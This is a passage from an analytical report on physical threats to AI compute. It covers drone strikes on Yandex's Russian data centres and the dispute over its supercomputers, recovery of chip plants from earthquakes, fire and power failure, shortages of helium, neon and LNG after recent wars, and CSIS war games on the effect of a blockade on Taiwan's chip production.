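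Ukraine struck a St Petersburg data centre serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Later that month it hit a finance ministry site that reportedly holds tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. The campaign then appears to have slowed, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), published on 11 November, mentions only October strikes. It estimates that the facilities hit make up roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. That figure comes from the newspaper's coverage of 12 October, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites.

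Kyiv called the strikes retaliation. Unlike Iran, Israel and the United States, both Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they are bound by treaty not to attack civilian objects in reprisal. Each side therefore needs a military justification for each site it hits, whatever the other side did first.

It isn't clear why the air defences near the Yandex sites failed. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told the Associated Press that Russia has too few defences for such a large country. Russia's digital development ministry has since discussed protecting data centres with the military. An August decree by President Vladimir Putin already lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

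### Services and data lost

Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but it lost three in four days. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had also faced the loss of more data centres than they had prepared for.

The Sasovo strike alone cut Yandex's network connectivity to about 70% of normal, as measured by the monitoring group NetBlocks and reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites the same day but warned that customers might be unable to create new cloud resources. After the other two strikes, people across Russia had trouble with banking, online shopping and taxis, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex restricted downloads from its file-storage service to keep other services running. Users also faced lasting disruption to Yandex's assistant Alisa and to AI chatbots.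 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, suggested that the strikes had also reduced bot activity on social media, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this.

Most services were back by 11 November, but some customer data was lost. On 10 November Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the remaining 2.84%. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and those customers' lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

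EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) reports that Yandex did not disclose how much data was lost, how many customers were affected or how it calculated the percentage. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from Yandex's 2025 results that the loss could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, which would imply a total of about 3.5 million terabytes. The Moscow Times interprets the percentage as a share of the data affected by the strikes, not of everything in the cloud, in which case the loss would be smaller. Even a small share could include all of a particular business's data.

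Since the strikes, Yandex has switched backups on by default for new virtual machines. Customers previously had to turn them on themselves, and some evidently didn't. The company has also opened availability zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The locations may not stay secret, because large data centres are hard to hide, but a backup at another site helps even if an attacker finds the first one.

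### The dispute over the supercomputers

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed the third, Galushkin. Yandex did not comment on their condition until 26 October, nearly three weeks after the first strike. By then, outsiders had published two estimates of how long recovery would take.

Sources in the IT market told the Russian business daily Kommersant that replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months. They said Yandex would be buying "on the most expensive market in recent years" because of a worldwide shortage of computing hardware. Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) summarises their account, which covers equipment in general, not AI hardware specifically. Much of the equipment in a cloud data centre is ordinary servers and storage.

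T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, interviewed four computing specialists who were much more pessimistic about the AI hardware. Meduza published the article in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The specialists argued that a fire can ruin servers the flames never reach. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and past the racks, and in a fire the same fans can pull in soot. Carbon conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can bridge the narrow gaps between its contacts and cause short circuits. Other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists said cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

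Yandex's data centres do use outside air for cooling, as its page *Energy efficiency* describes. But the specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings, without inspecting the machines. How much soot got in would depend on the filters, where the fire was, and presumably how soon the fans stopped. Liquid cooling protects components better in a fire. Yandex began introducing it in summer 2026, though the specialists doubted that the company had converted all its sites.

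Yandex then announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. It said they would rejoin its services "once brought back online" (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026), so they were not yet running. CNews found no restart date (*Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three work independently of one another (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026), so Yandex could restart them one at a time and in different places.

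Only Yandex, and perhaps the Russian authorities, had access to the hardware. Yandex had reasons to play down the damage, since it needed to reassure customers and did not want to tell Ukraine that the strikes had worked. But it admitted to permanent data loss two weeks later and had withdrawn its annual revenue forecast by then, so it was not hiding all the bad news. The Kommersant estimate is compatible with Yandex's account, because a company can need six months to replace ordinary servers even if its supercomputers survive. The specialists' conclusion that the computing capacity had suffered serious damage is much harder to reconcile with that account. The supercomputers probably survived largely intact, but the only direct evidence is Yandex's own statement.

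An independent inspection would settle the question, though Russia is unlikely to allow one during the war. The next best evidence would be a new performance test followed by months of steady operation, because corrosion can take time to cause faults. The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers doesn't help because, as Antipov explains in *Суперкомпьютеры России*, it records a past test result rather than whether a machine is working today. A new Yandex language model would be weaker evidence than it looks, since the company could have trained it on other chips.

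Even if Yandex is right, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were out of use for at least 18 days and Galushkin for at least 15, so training time was lost whether or not the chips were damaged.

### Why the same damage lasts longer in Russia

Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Yandex and Sberbank bought foreign hardware directly, as T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes. Western sanctions ended these direct purchases. The internet activist Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that equipment still arrives, but indirectly and at high cost, through sellers who are not afraid of sanctions. Russia's own chip plants, some of which Ukraine has also attacked, cannot make a substitute for Nvidia's processors.

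The more slowly a company can get new chips, the longer it takes to recover from a loss. A company that loses 2% of its chips and receives 5% more every month makes up the loss in less than two weeks. If it can obtain only 0.25% a month through intermediaries, it needs eight months, during which its competitors keep expanding.

Sanctions have not completely stopped the flow of chips to Russia. Moscow State University's newest supercomputer, worth $37.4 million, contains smuggled Nvidia chips, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. But smugglers who can supply one university may not be able to supply a company that has to re-equip several data-centre halls. ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026) reports that companies in neighbouring Kazakhstan are planning data centres with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems.

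Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, and Sberbank is negotiating to buy some. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in June that software is an even greater obstacle than hardware, because the industry writes its AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform. The Russian technology group T1 ran more than 20 AI models on various accelerators and found no full replacement for Nvidia. For some uses, such as searching a company's documents, the alternatives gave comparable answers at less than half the cost, according to Компьютерра's *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена* (2026). These results concern running finished models, so they offer less help to a company that has lost its training cluster.

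Russian law also makes it harder to protect data from attack, because it requires companies to store data in Russia. Ukraine could keep copies of its data beyond the range of Russian drones, but Yandex's Russian customers had much less freedom to move theirs out of reach.

### Why the AI frontier barely noticed

Yandex's three supercomputers are important to Russia but small by world standards. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, a model launched in 2020, according to Yandex's page *Supercomputers*. On Linpack, a standard speed test, the three together reach about 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations a second. El Capitan, an American machine that came second in the November 2026 ranking, reaches 1,809 petaflops, so the Yandex machines combined have less than 3% of its speed. Linpack measures scientific computing and is only a rough guide to AI performance,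 but the gap is too large for a better test to eliminate.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race and to set Russia's own efforts back further. Most AI compute belongs to a few American companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). The leading developers also don't depend on Russian models. Russia lags behind the United States and China by up to nine months according to Sberbank, and by as much as three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council. Sberbank's estimate looks generous, and the company has a product to sell.

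### The Gulf and Russian campaigns compared

Iran and Ukraine both seem to have hit data centres deliberately, though there is little evidence that AI was the main target in either case. Reuters thought the October strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, and the choice of Sasovo and Balakovo is consistent with that. But Ukraine also hit a social network, a tax database, oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses, which looks more like a campaign against the Russian economy in general. Iran's motives were similarly mixed, although it attacked an American company in third countries, while Ukraine attacked Russian companies in Russia.

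In both cases, drones started fires, and precautions meant for the loss of one site failed when several were lost in quick succession. Yandex's and Amazon's data losses are harder to compare because only Yandex published a percentage.

Yandex restored most of its services within about a month by moving them to data centres that were still working. Amazon's two Gulf regions have had no reopening date since the March attacks, but most of their customers have also resumed operations elsewhere. Yandex's recovery time is therefore not comparable with the continued closure of Amazon's regions, and neither company has rebuilt what it lost. If Kommersant's sources are right, Yandex will finish replacing equipment around April 2027. Yandex has a stronger incentive than Amazon to rebuild quickly, because it cannot send its Russian customers to Frankfurt.

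Strikes affected AI more in Russia than in the Gulf. In Russia, they temporarily took all three of a leading national developer's training machines out of service, whereas the Gulf's largest AI cluster was still under construction when the war there began.

Neither campaign has reached a leading AI training site, and extrapolating to one is risky. Kaluga's 63 megawatts are about 6% of the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. The newest AI racks mostly use liquid cooling, which should reduce the danger from soot but leaves them dependent on pumps and pipes that a strike could break. Unlike Yandex, the owner of a leading training site could order new chips openly, if the chip plants were still delivering them.

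## Accidents and shortages: what happens when chip plants stop

As of December 2026, nobody has bombed a plant that makes leading AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from earthquakes, a fire and a power failure at modern chip plants, and from Ukrainian strikes on an older plant in Russia. Two wars have also cut chipmakers off from some materials. Plants have recovered from accidents within days to a few months, and the shortages of materials have so far done much less harm than many feared.

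### Why a short stop is expensive

A chip plant has wafers at every stage of production. A batch can take 45 to 60 days to make, according to an *Austin American-Statesman* report reprinted in *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*, and the newest processes take longer. Suppose a plant starts 1,000 wafers a day and each takes 60 days, so that 60,000 are in process. If the plant stops for a day and every wafer survives, it loses 1,000 wafers of output. If the stop also ruins a tenth of the wafers in process, the plant loses 7,000. If the stop ruins all of them, the plant loses 61,000 and finishes no wafers for two months after it restarts.

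Power cuts ruin wafers in several ways. Vacuum pumps stop, furnaces cool, and the quartz tubes inside them can crack. The fans that push air through the cleanroom's filters also stop, so dust settles on wafers and machines. Some wafers spoil while waiting between steps because their exposed surfaces react with the air. Backup generators usually power safety systems and some critical equipment, but a large plant uses too much electricity for them to sustain production. When the power returns, engineers have to clean and recalibrate the machines and run test wafers before resuming normal work.

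Earthquakes can do similar harm without a power cut. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, must line up each layer to within a few nanometres of the one below, and shaking can disturb that alignment even if nothing breaks.

If a machine is beyond repair, recovery can take as long as the wait for a new one. Few companies make these machines. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require, and customers normally order them more than a year ahead.

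### Earthquakes in Taiwan

An earthquake with a magnitude of about 7.6 killed more than 2,400 people in Taiwan on 21 September 1999. The chip plants were mostly in Hsinchu, over 100 kilometres from the epicentre, and suffered little structural damage. But the earthquake wrecked part of the grid that supplied the north, and the plants stopped for several days, mainly because they had no power. Broken quartz parts slowed the restart. Most plants were close to normal output within about two weeks, partly because the government gave them priority when restoring electricity.

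Taiwan's chipmakers have since secured their machines better. When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off the east coast on 3 April 2024, TSMC restarted more than 70% of its equipment within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*, whose headline mistakes Korean won for Taiwan dollars, reports that the power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. Its loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion, which lowered its gross profit margin for the quarter by half a percentage point.

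A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC more when it struck southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025. The company evacuated staff and halted production at its central and southern sites. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites a press estimate of up to 20,000 affected. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. The loss was probably larger because of the epicentre's location, since the shaking was strongest near the company's southern plants, which make many of its most valuable chips. It was still less than 2% of TSMC's January revenue.

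Both recent earthquakes are evidence that TSMC can restart quickly when its buildings, machines and power supply survive. They provide much less information about how quickly it could restart a plant with structural damage. TSMC may also find it harder to make up lost wafers now than in 2024, because its most advanced lines are fully booked.

### A fire in Japan and a power failure in Texas

The best-documented case of physical damage is a fire on 19 March 2021 at Renesas' plant in Naka, Japan, which makes many chips for cars. The fire burned about 600 square metres of one production building. Renesas first counted 11 damaged machines and later 23. The count probably rose because of smoke and soot, which spread further than flames according to the specialists who assessed the Yandex fires.

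The production line at Renesas' Naka factory restarted on 17 April 2021, 29 days after the fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 9 Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory Naka Factory Fire* puts capacity at 88% of the pre-fire level by the end of May. The last replacement machine, used to polish wafers flat, arrived on 27 May, ten weeks after the fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) says full production resumed on 24 June, after 97 days. ChannelNews' *Fire-Damaged Chip Factory Back To 100% From Next Week* reports that shipments recovered later than production, and at different times for different products.

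Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent staff to help at the Renesas site, and machine makers found replacements during a worldwide chip shortage. The damage also covered only a small part of one building, so 97 days is a short recovery time for a fire that destroys machines.

Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost over a month of production after extreme cold overwhelmed the state's power grid in February 2021. The plant began shutting down on 16 February. The grid emergency ended within days, but Kim (2021) reports that output did not reach 90% of normal until 31 March, 43 days later. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, which the trade publication DCD converts to roughly $270 million to $360 million. That works out at about $3,800 to $5,100 a wafer. The plant used older processes, from 14 to 65 nanometres, and wafers carrying leading AI chips are worth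 several times as much.

The shutdown could have been worse. Samsung had time to prepare because it knew in advance that the power and water would be cut off, and executive Han Seung-hoon told investors that recovery was faster than expected, as SamMobile reported. The company also immediately sent about 300 employees to the plant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown*.

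The same power failure closed plants belonging to several companies. King (2021) reported in *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* that NXP, a Dutch maker of car chips, idled two plants in the Austin area. Infineon of Germany also lost production. Car chips were already scarce, and the Renesas fire followed a month later. How much an accident harms customers depends heavily on whether other plants have spare capacity at the time.

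### Strikes on Kremniy El

The attacks on Kremniy El, a plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, are the closest precedent for what could happen to a chip plant in a war over Taiwan, though Kremniy El makes far simpler components than AI processors. Ukraine says the plant supplies parts for Russian missiles and air defences, and has attacked it repeatedly. After drones hit it on 19 October 2024, the company announced a temporary halt and reported damage to buildings and energy infrastructure (Artemchuk, 2024, *One of Russia's largest microelectronics manufacturers halts operations temporarily*). Militarnyi's *Microelectronics plant halts production after UAV attack* adds that sanctions made it hard to buy spare parts for the repairs.

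Another strike stopped the plant again on 24 January 2025, so it must have resumed at least some work within 97 days. Six drones damaged production facilities and a warehouse of finished products, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Drones strike Bryansk Kremniy EL plant again* reports a further attack that April.

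On 10 March 2026 Ukraine struck the Kremniy El chip plant in Bryansk with Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which carry much larger warheads than most drones. The regional governor said the strike killed six people and injured 42 in the city, and called it an act of terror (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff claimed that the strike had destroyed the roof of the main production building and halted output for about six months (RBC-Ukraine, *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months*). A partisan group that supports Ukraine later said production had still not restarted (Ukrinform, *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production*). Both the General Staff and the partisan group have an interest in the strike appearing successful, so the six-month figure is best treated as a claim.

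| Event | Time stopped | Output or money lost | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 (Hsinchu plants) | Several days | No reliable total | About two weeks at most plants |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 (TSMC) | Hours to three days, depending on the machine | About NT$3 billion after insurance | Three days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | Up to a few days | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance; up to 20,000 wafers affected (press estimate) | A few days |
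| Fire at Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | 29 days | All of the line's output for 29 days and part of it for 68 more | 97 days |
| Power failure at Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | More than a month | About 71,000 wafers; 300–400 billion won | 90% after 43 days; full by late April |
| Drone strike on Kremniy El, October 2024 | Unknown, but less than 97 days | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Missile strike on Kremniy El, March 2026 | About six months, according to Ukraine | Not disclosed | Unknown |

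### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

A plant can also stop because it runs out of a material. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this seem likely by cutting the supply of neon, which makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print many layers of a chip. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, had produced about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped work after the invasion. Prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon.

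Chipmakers had faced a milder version of this crisis in 2014, when neon prices jumped after Russia seized Crimea. Many had since built up stocks, found other suppliers or cut their lasers' gas use. Their stocks gave producers elsewhere, especially in China, time to increase output. Neon comes from the air, and large steelworks already run the air-separation equipment needed to collect it, so other countries could add supply within months.

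### Helium and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Helium looked like a harder case. Companies obtain it from certain natural gas fields, so they cannot set up new production wherever there is a steelworks. Qatar supplies about 30% of the world's helium. Chip plants use it to cool wafers and find leaks. Simorre (2026) concludes in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, that no substitute is viable on a large scale. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip plant use helium, the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press reported in October.

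Asian chipmakers relied heavily on helium from Qatar when the war with Iran began. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, mostly helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea's share was 64.7%, Tom's Hardware reported.

Iranian strikes in March damaged the gas complex at Ras Laffan and cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%, or about 4% of world supply. The damage will take years to repair. The much larger loss came from the general halt in gas production and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which kept the rest of Qatar's helium from customers. The plants that produce that helium are mostly intact, so those exports could resume fairly quickly once shipping is safe.

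Spot prices for helium, charged for immediate delivery, had doubled by late March, but Fortune (2026) noted that spot sales normally make up about 2% of the market. Most helium is sold under long-term contracts, where prices rose less. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its prices by more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). By October the spot price had tripled, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. That was still below an earlier peak of over $2,000, according to Cailian Press.

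### Why the chip plants kept running

The helium market had a surplus before the war. Fortune (2026) puts supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Without Qatar's 30%, supply would fall to about 129 million, 41 million a year short of demand. The industrial gas company Linde has a storage cavern in Texas that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, enough to cover that shortfall for two years if it were full. The cavern opened only in July 2025, so it may have held much less.

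Chip plants cannot keep large helium reserves of their own because liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in its containers. A consultant cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply. Samsung and SK Hynix said in March that they had enough for several months (The Star, *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*, 2026), but that probably includes gas that suppliers were holding for them.

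TSMC also recycles 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, from the research firm TechInsights. At a 90% recovery rate, a plant needs a tenth as much new gas as one that recycles none. TSMC expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, much as chipmakers prepared after 2014 for a loss of neon.

Chipmakers' strongest protection against the loss of Qatar's helium was probably money. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, and the 70% that comes from other countries is nearly three times what they need. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's told Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that chipmakers' profit margins let them outbid almost every other user. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an AI processor, so TSMC can pay several times the usual price with little effect on its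 profits, while hospitals and research laboratories often can't afford to.

Money is less useful if governments block exports. Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China introduced a temporary ban on 10 July (Hsiao (2026), *China's temporary helium export ban*). American producers replaced much of the lost supply. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and related gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). But the US government sold its helium reserve in 2024, and its Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026 (St. John (2026), *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Asian chipmakers have largely replaced their dependence on one country with dependence on the United States, which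 has its own reasons to keep the chip plants open.

No chip output is known to have been lost. In mid-May, ten weeks into the shortage, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's production or sales. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the cost of securing its supplies to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point each quarter. In late June, TSMC, Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported little or no effect. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any plant closing. However, Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

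If the helium shortage worsens, AI chips will probably be the last affected. Smaller companies making older chips have thinner margins and often no recycling equipment, and Simorre found that some in Taiwan already face longer delivery times and lower profits. According to S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, shutdowns are less likely than a gradual shift of scarce capacity to the most profitable products. Cars and consumer electronics would then run short first. Those shortages would be hard to attribute to helium, because demand from AI data centres had made memory chips scarce before the war, as the think tank ORF Middle East points out.

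### Gas for Taiwan's and South Korea's power stations

The loss of liquefied natural gas (LNG) was a more immediate danger to Taiwan, which generated nearly 48% of its electricity from LNG in 2025. Qatar supplied about a third of that gas, enough for about 16% of the island's electricity. TSMC alone uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Taiwan had enough LNG in storage for only 11 days, compared with about three weeks for Japan and at least 52 days for South Korea (Taipei Times (2026)).

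Taiwan's state-owned importer, CPC, avoided a shortage by buying gas elsewhere. No Qatari cargoes reached the island in April or May, but deliveries from the United States tripled to about 1.33 million tonnes over March to May, according to S&P Global (2026). Some ships had been bound for Japan and South Korea, and Simorre reports that both countries apparently cooperated, partly because they want Taiwan's chip production to continue. The benchmark price for LNG in north-east Asia rose from about $10–11 per million British thermal units in late February to over $25 in early March, then ranged from the high teens to the low twenties through May.

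Power companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also burned more coal (Energy Connects, *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market*). South Korea also had much larger gas stocks. In May, the Taiwanese government said there had been no electricity shortage since the war began (Energy Connects, *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, 2026). Supply was still stable in late July, though officials had brought forward their winter planning after the conflict spread to the Red Sea (Chuang, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, 2026).

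The state has paid most of the extra fuel costs. Taipower, the state electricity company, expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion (about $3.8 billion) in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). The government nevertheless kept electricity prices unchanged through December and sought NT$71.1 billion in public funding instead (Liu, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*, 2026). TSMC therefore had neither a power cut nor a higher electricity price. Simorre warns that these losses leave Taiwan's energy companies with less to invest in storage and a stronger grid, which the island would need in a more serious crisis.

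The gas supply had only partly recovered by winter. In September, Qatar extended its suspension of deliveries to major Asian and European buyers into November and early December (The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026)). Loadings at Ras Laffan rose in early November, but only to about half the pre-war rate, and ships passing through Hormuz were still being attacked (gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026)). A cold winter would increase competition between Asia and Europe for the remaining gas.

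### Bromine and other chemicals

There is less evidence on other chemicals. Korean industry officials warned in March about bromine, which suppliers use to make a gas for etching circuits. A large share of the world's bromine comes from the Dead Sea, so war in the region could disrupt supply, although shipments do not have to pass through Hormuz. heise's *Prolonged Iran conflict could worsen memory crisis* reports that South Korean chipmakers depend on more than a dozen Middle Eastern products, and that a member of the country's parliament warned that production could be disrupted if some became unavailable.

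Hutcheson's finding for the first ten weeks also applies to these materials, because a shortage of any of them would have reduced production. Running out of an inexpensive chemical used in every wafer can stop a plant as completely as a broken machine can. The finding does not show how close any plant came to running out.

### How far the evidence applies to war

Most of these recoveries depended on outside help. Engineers could travel to the damaged plant, manufacturers could deliver new machines, and other suppliers could replace missing materials. A war could cut off all three at once. Taiwan got through the loss of Qatari gas because ships from America and Australia could still dock at its ports, but a blockade would threaten those ships too.

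A delay in one part of a repair can hold up a plant's full recovery. Renesas received its last machine 69 days after the fire and needed another 28 days to reach full production. If that machine had taken a year to arrive, full recovery would have taken about 13 months, however quickly the company cleaned the building. A large attack could also destroy machines at several plants, whose owners would then compete for replacements from the same few manufacturers.

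Kremniy El's recovery is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. The plant restarted at least partly within about three months of the October 2024 strike, despite sanctions and the risk of another attack. But its technology is old, and Russia could still move people and equipment to Bryansk by land. Ukraine also struck the plant at least four times in 17 months, and accident records don't reflect the danger of repeated attacks.

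Companies' success in replacing neon and helium doesn't mean they could replace chips as easily. Helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar once suppliers have purified it. The British think tank Chatham House argues in *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) that chips are much harder to stockpile or substitute, because a buyer who switches to a different chip must alter its software and repeat certification. Outbidding other customers also works only if someone else has the product to sell. Nvidia could pay almost any price for an advanced processor, but few other plants could make one if TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped.

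War could be less damaging than an accident in one respect, because it may come with more warning. Advance notice gave Samsung time to prepare in Texas, and a military build-up around Taiwan might give TSMC days or weeks to finish some wafers and shut down its machines safely. That would make a later restart faster if the buildings survived. But TSMC would have to stop production before anyone knew whether a war was coming, and it would lose many thousands of wafers if the alarm was false.

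## War games: what would happen to Taiwan's chip plants

Accidents show how chip plants recover when outside help can reach them. In a war, that help might not get through, so analysts use war games to study that case. Players act as the governments or commanders on each side and choose their moves, rules determine what each move achieves, and the players respond to the result.

War games cannot show how likely a war is or the odds of winning one. The organisers choose which assumptions to test, so the share of games that Taiwan wins depends partly on how many start with conditions that favour it.

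The most detailed public games come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Mark Cancian and two co-authors ran separate games on an invasion of Taiwan, a blockade and the use of nuclear weapons. They used unclassified data and assumed that Taiwan would resist. Only the blockade game includes a calculation of the effect on chip production, and none of the three includes one for AI compute.

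### An invasion

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. The rules were based partly on past operations, such as the Normandy landings, and partly on estimates of how well modern weapons work. For example, an interceptor fired from a warship had a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile. Ships fired two interceptors at each missile, which raised the chance to 91% (1 − 0.3²).

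In past attacks on warships that were alert and defending themselves, 27% of cruise missiles hit, compared with roughly 6% to 7% in the main version of the game. Another version therefore used a 25% hit rate. This change hurt China more, because it had many more ships within range of enemy missiles.

China lost quickly in two of the three games played under the assumptions judged most likely, and the third ended in a stalemate that was turning against it. Taiwan also kept its autonomy in most of the other scenarios, although two runs continued until China had conquered the whole island. A successful defence required American forces to join within days and fight from bases in Japan. When the defence succeeded, the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

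The study scored each run by whether Taiwan remained autonomous and did not count economic damage, so Taiwan could win even if its chip industry was destroyed. Even a successful defence left the island "without electricity and basic services". In the run that ended in stalemate, Chinese troops landed in the south and captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it. TSMC makes its 3- and 5-nanometre chips in Tainan. The study did not estimate the damage to its plants, but fighting on that scale there would endanger them even if neither side aimed at them.

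Richard Chen, a former commander of Taiwan's navy who later became a legislator, criticised the game in DIGITIMES for inaccurate data and a narrow military focus. The narrow focus matters more for chips, because better missile data would still not show whether a plant had power.

### A blockade

The blockade game bears much more directly on chip supply. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports 26 runs set in 2028. Each side had four levels of escalation. At China's lowest level, its coast guard and maritime militia boarded merchant ships without opening fire. At its highest, its armed forces attacked Taiwan, American forces and in some cases Japan. CSIS staff played 21 runs at fixed levels, each covering 20 simulated weeks. Outside experts played the other five, each covering three to five weeks, and could escalate as they wished.

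Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. The game therefore tracked how many ships got through each week, how much electricity their fuel could generate and how that electricity was divided among homes and industries. As a baseline, the team calculated what would happen if nothing arrived.

| Week of a total blockade | Fuel that has run out | Electricity compared with normal | Chip and electronics production |
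|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Natural gas | 73% | Continues |
| 9 | Natural gas and coal | 24% | Virtually all stops |
| 21 | Natural gas, coal and oil | 17% | None |

Chip plants last until about the ninth week because the model gives them priority for electricity. Other manufacturing falls by half in week 3, while chipmakers keep their full supply until shortages threaten people's health and safety. When national electricity output drops to 40% of normal, chip and electronics makers get 56% of their usual supply. At 20% of normal output, they get 8%. A real government might decide differently, particularly in a hot summer.

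The model's estimate of how much a plant could produce on reduced power is probably too high. Suppose half of a plant's normal electricity use goes to keeping the air clean and the machines at the right temperature, whatever the output. A 44% cut would then leave 6% of the normal supply for production, down from 50%, and output would fall by 88%. TSMC could limit the loss by shutting some plants completely and running the others at full power, but it would have to choose which customers' chips to stop making.

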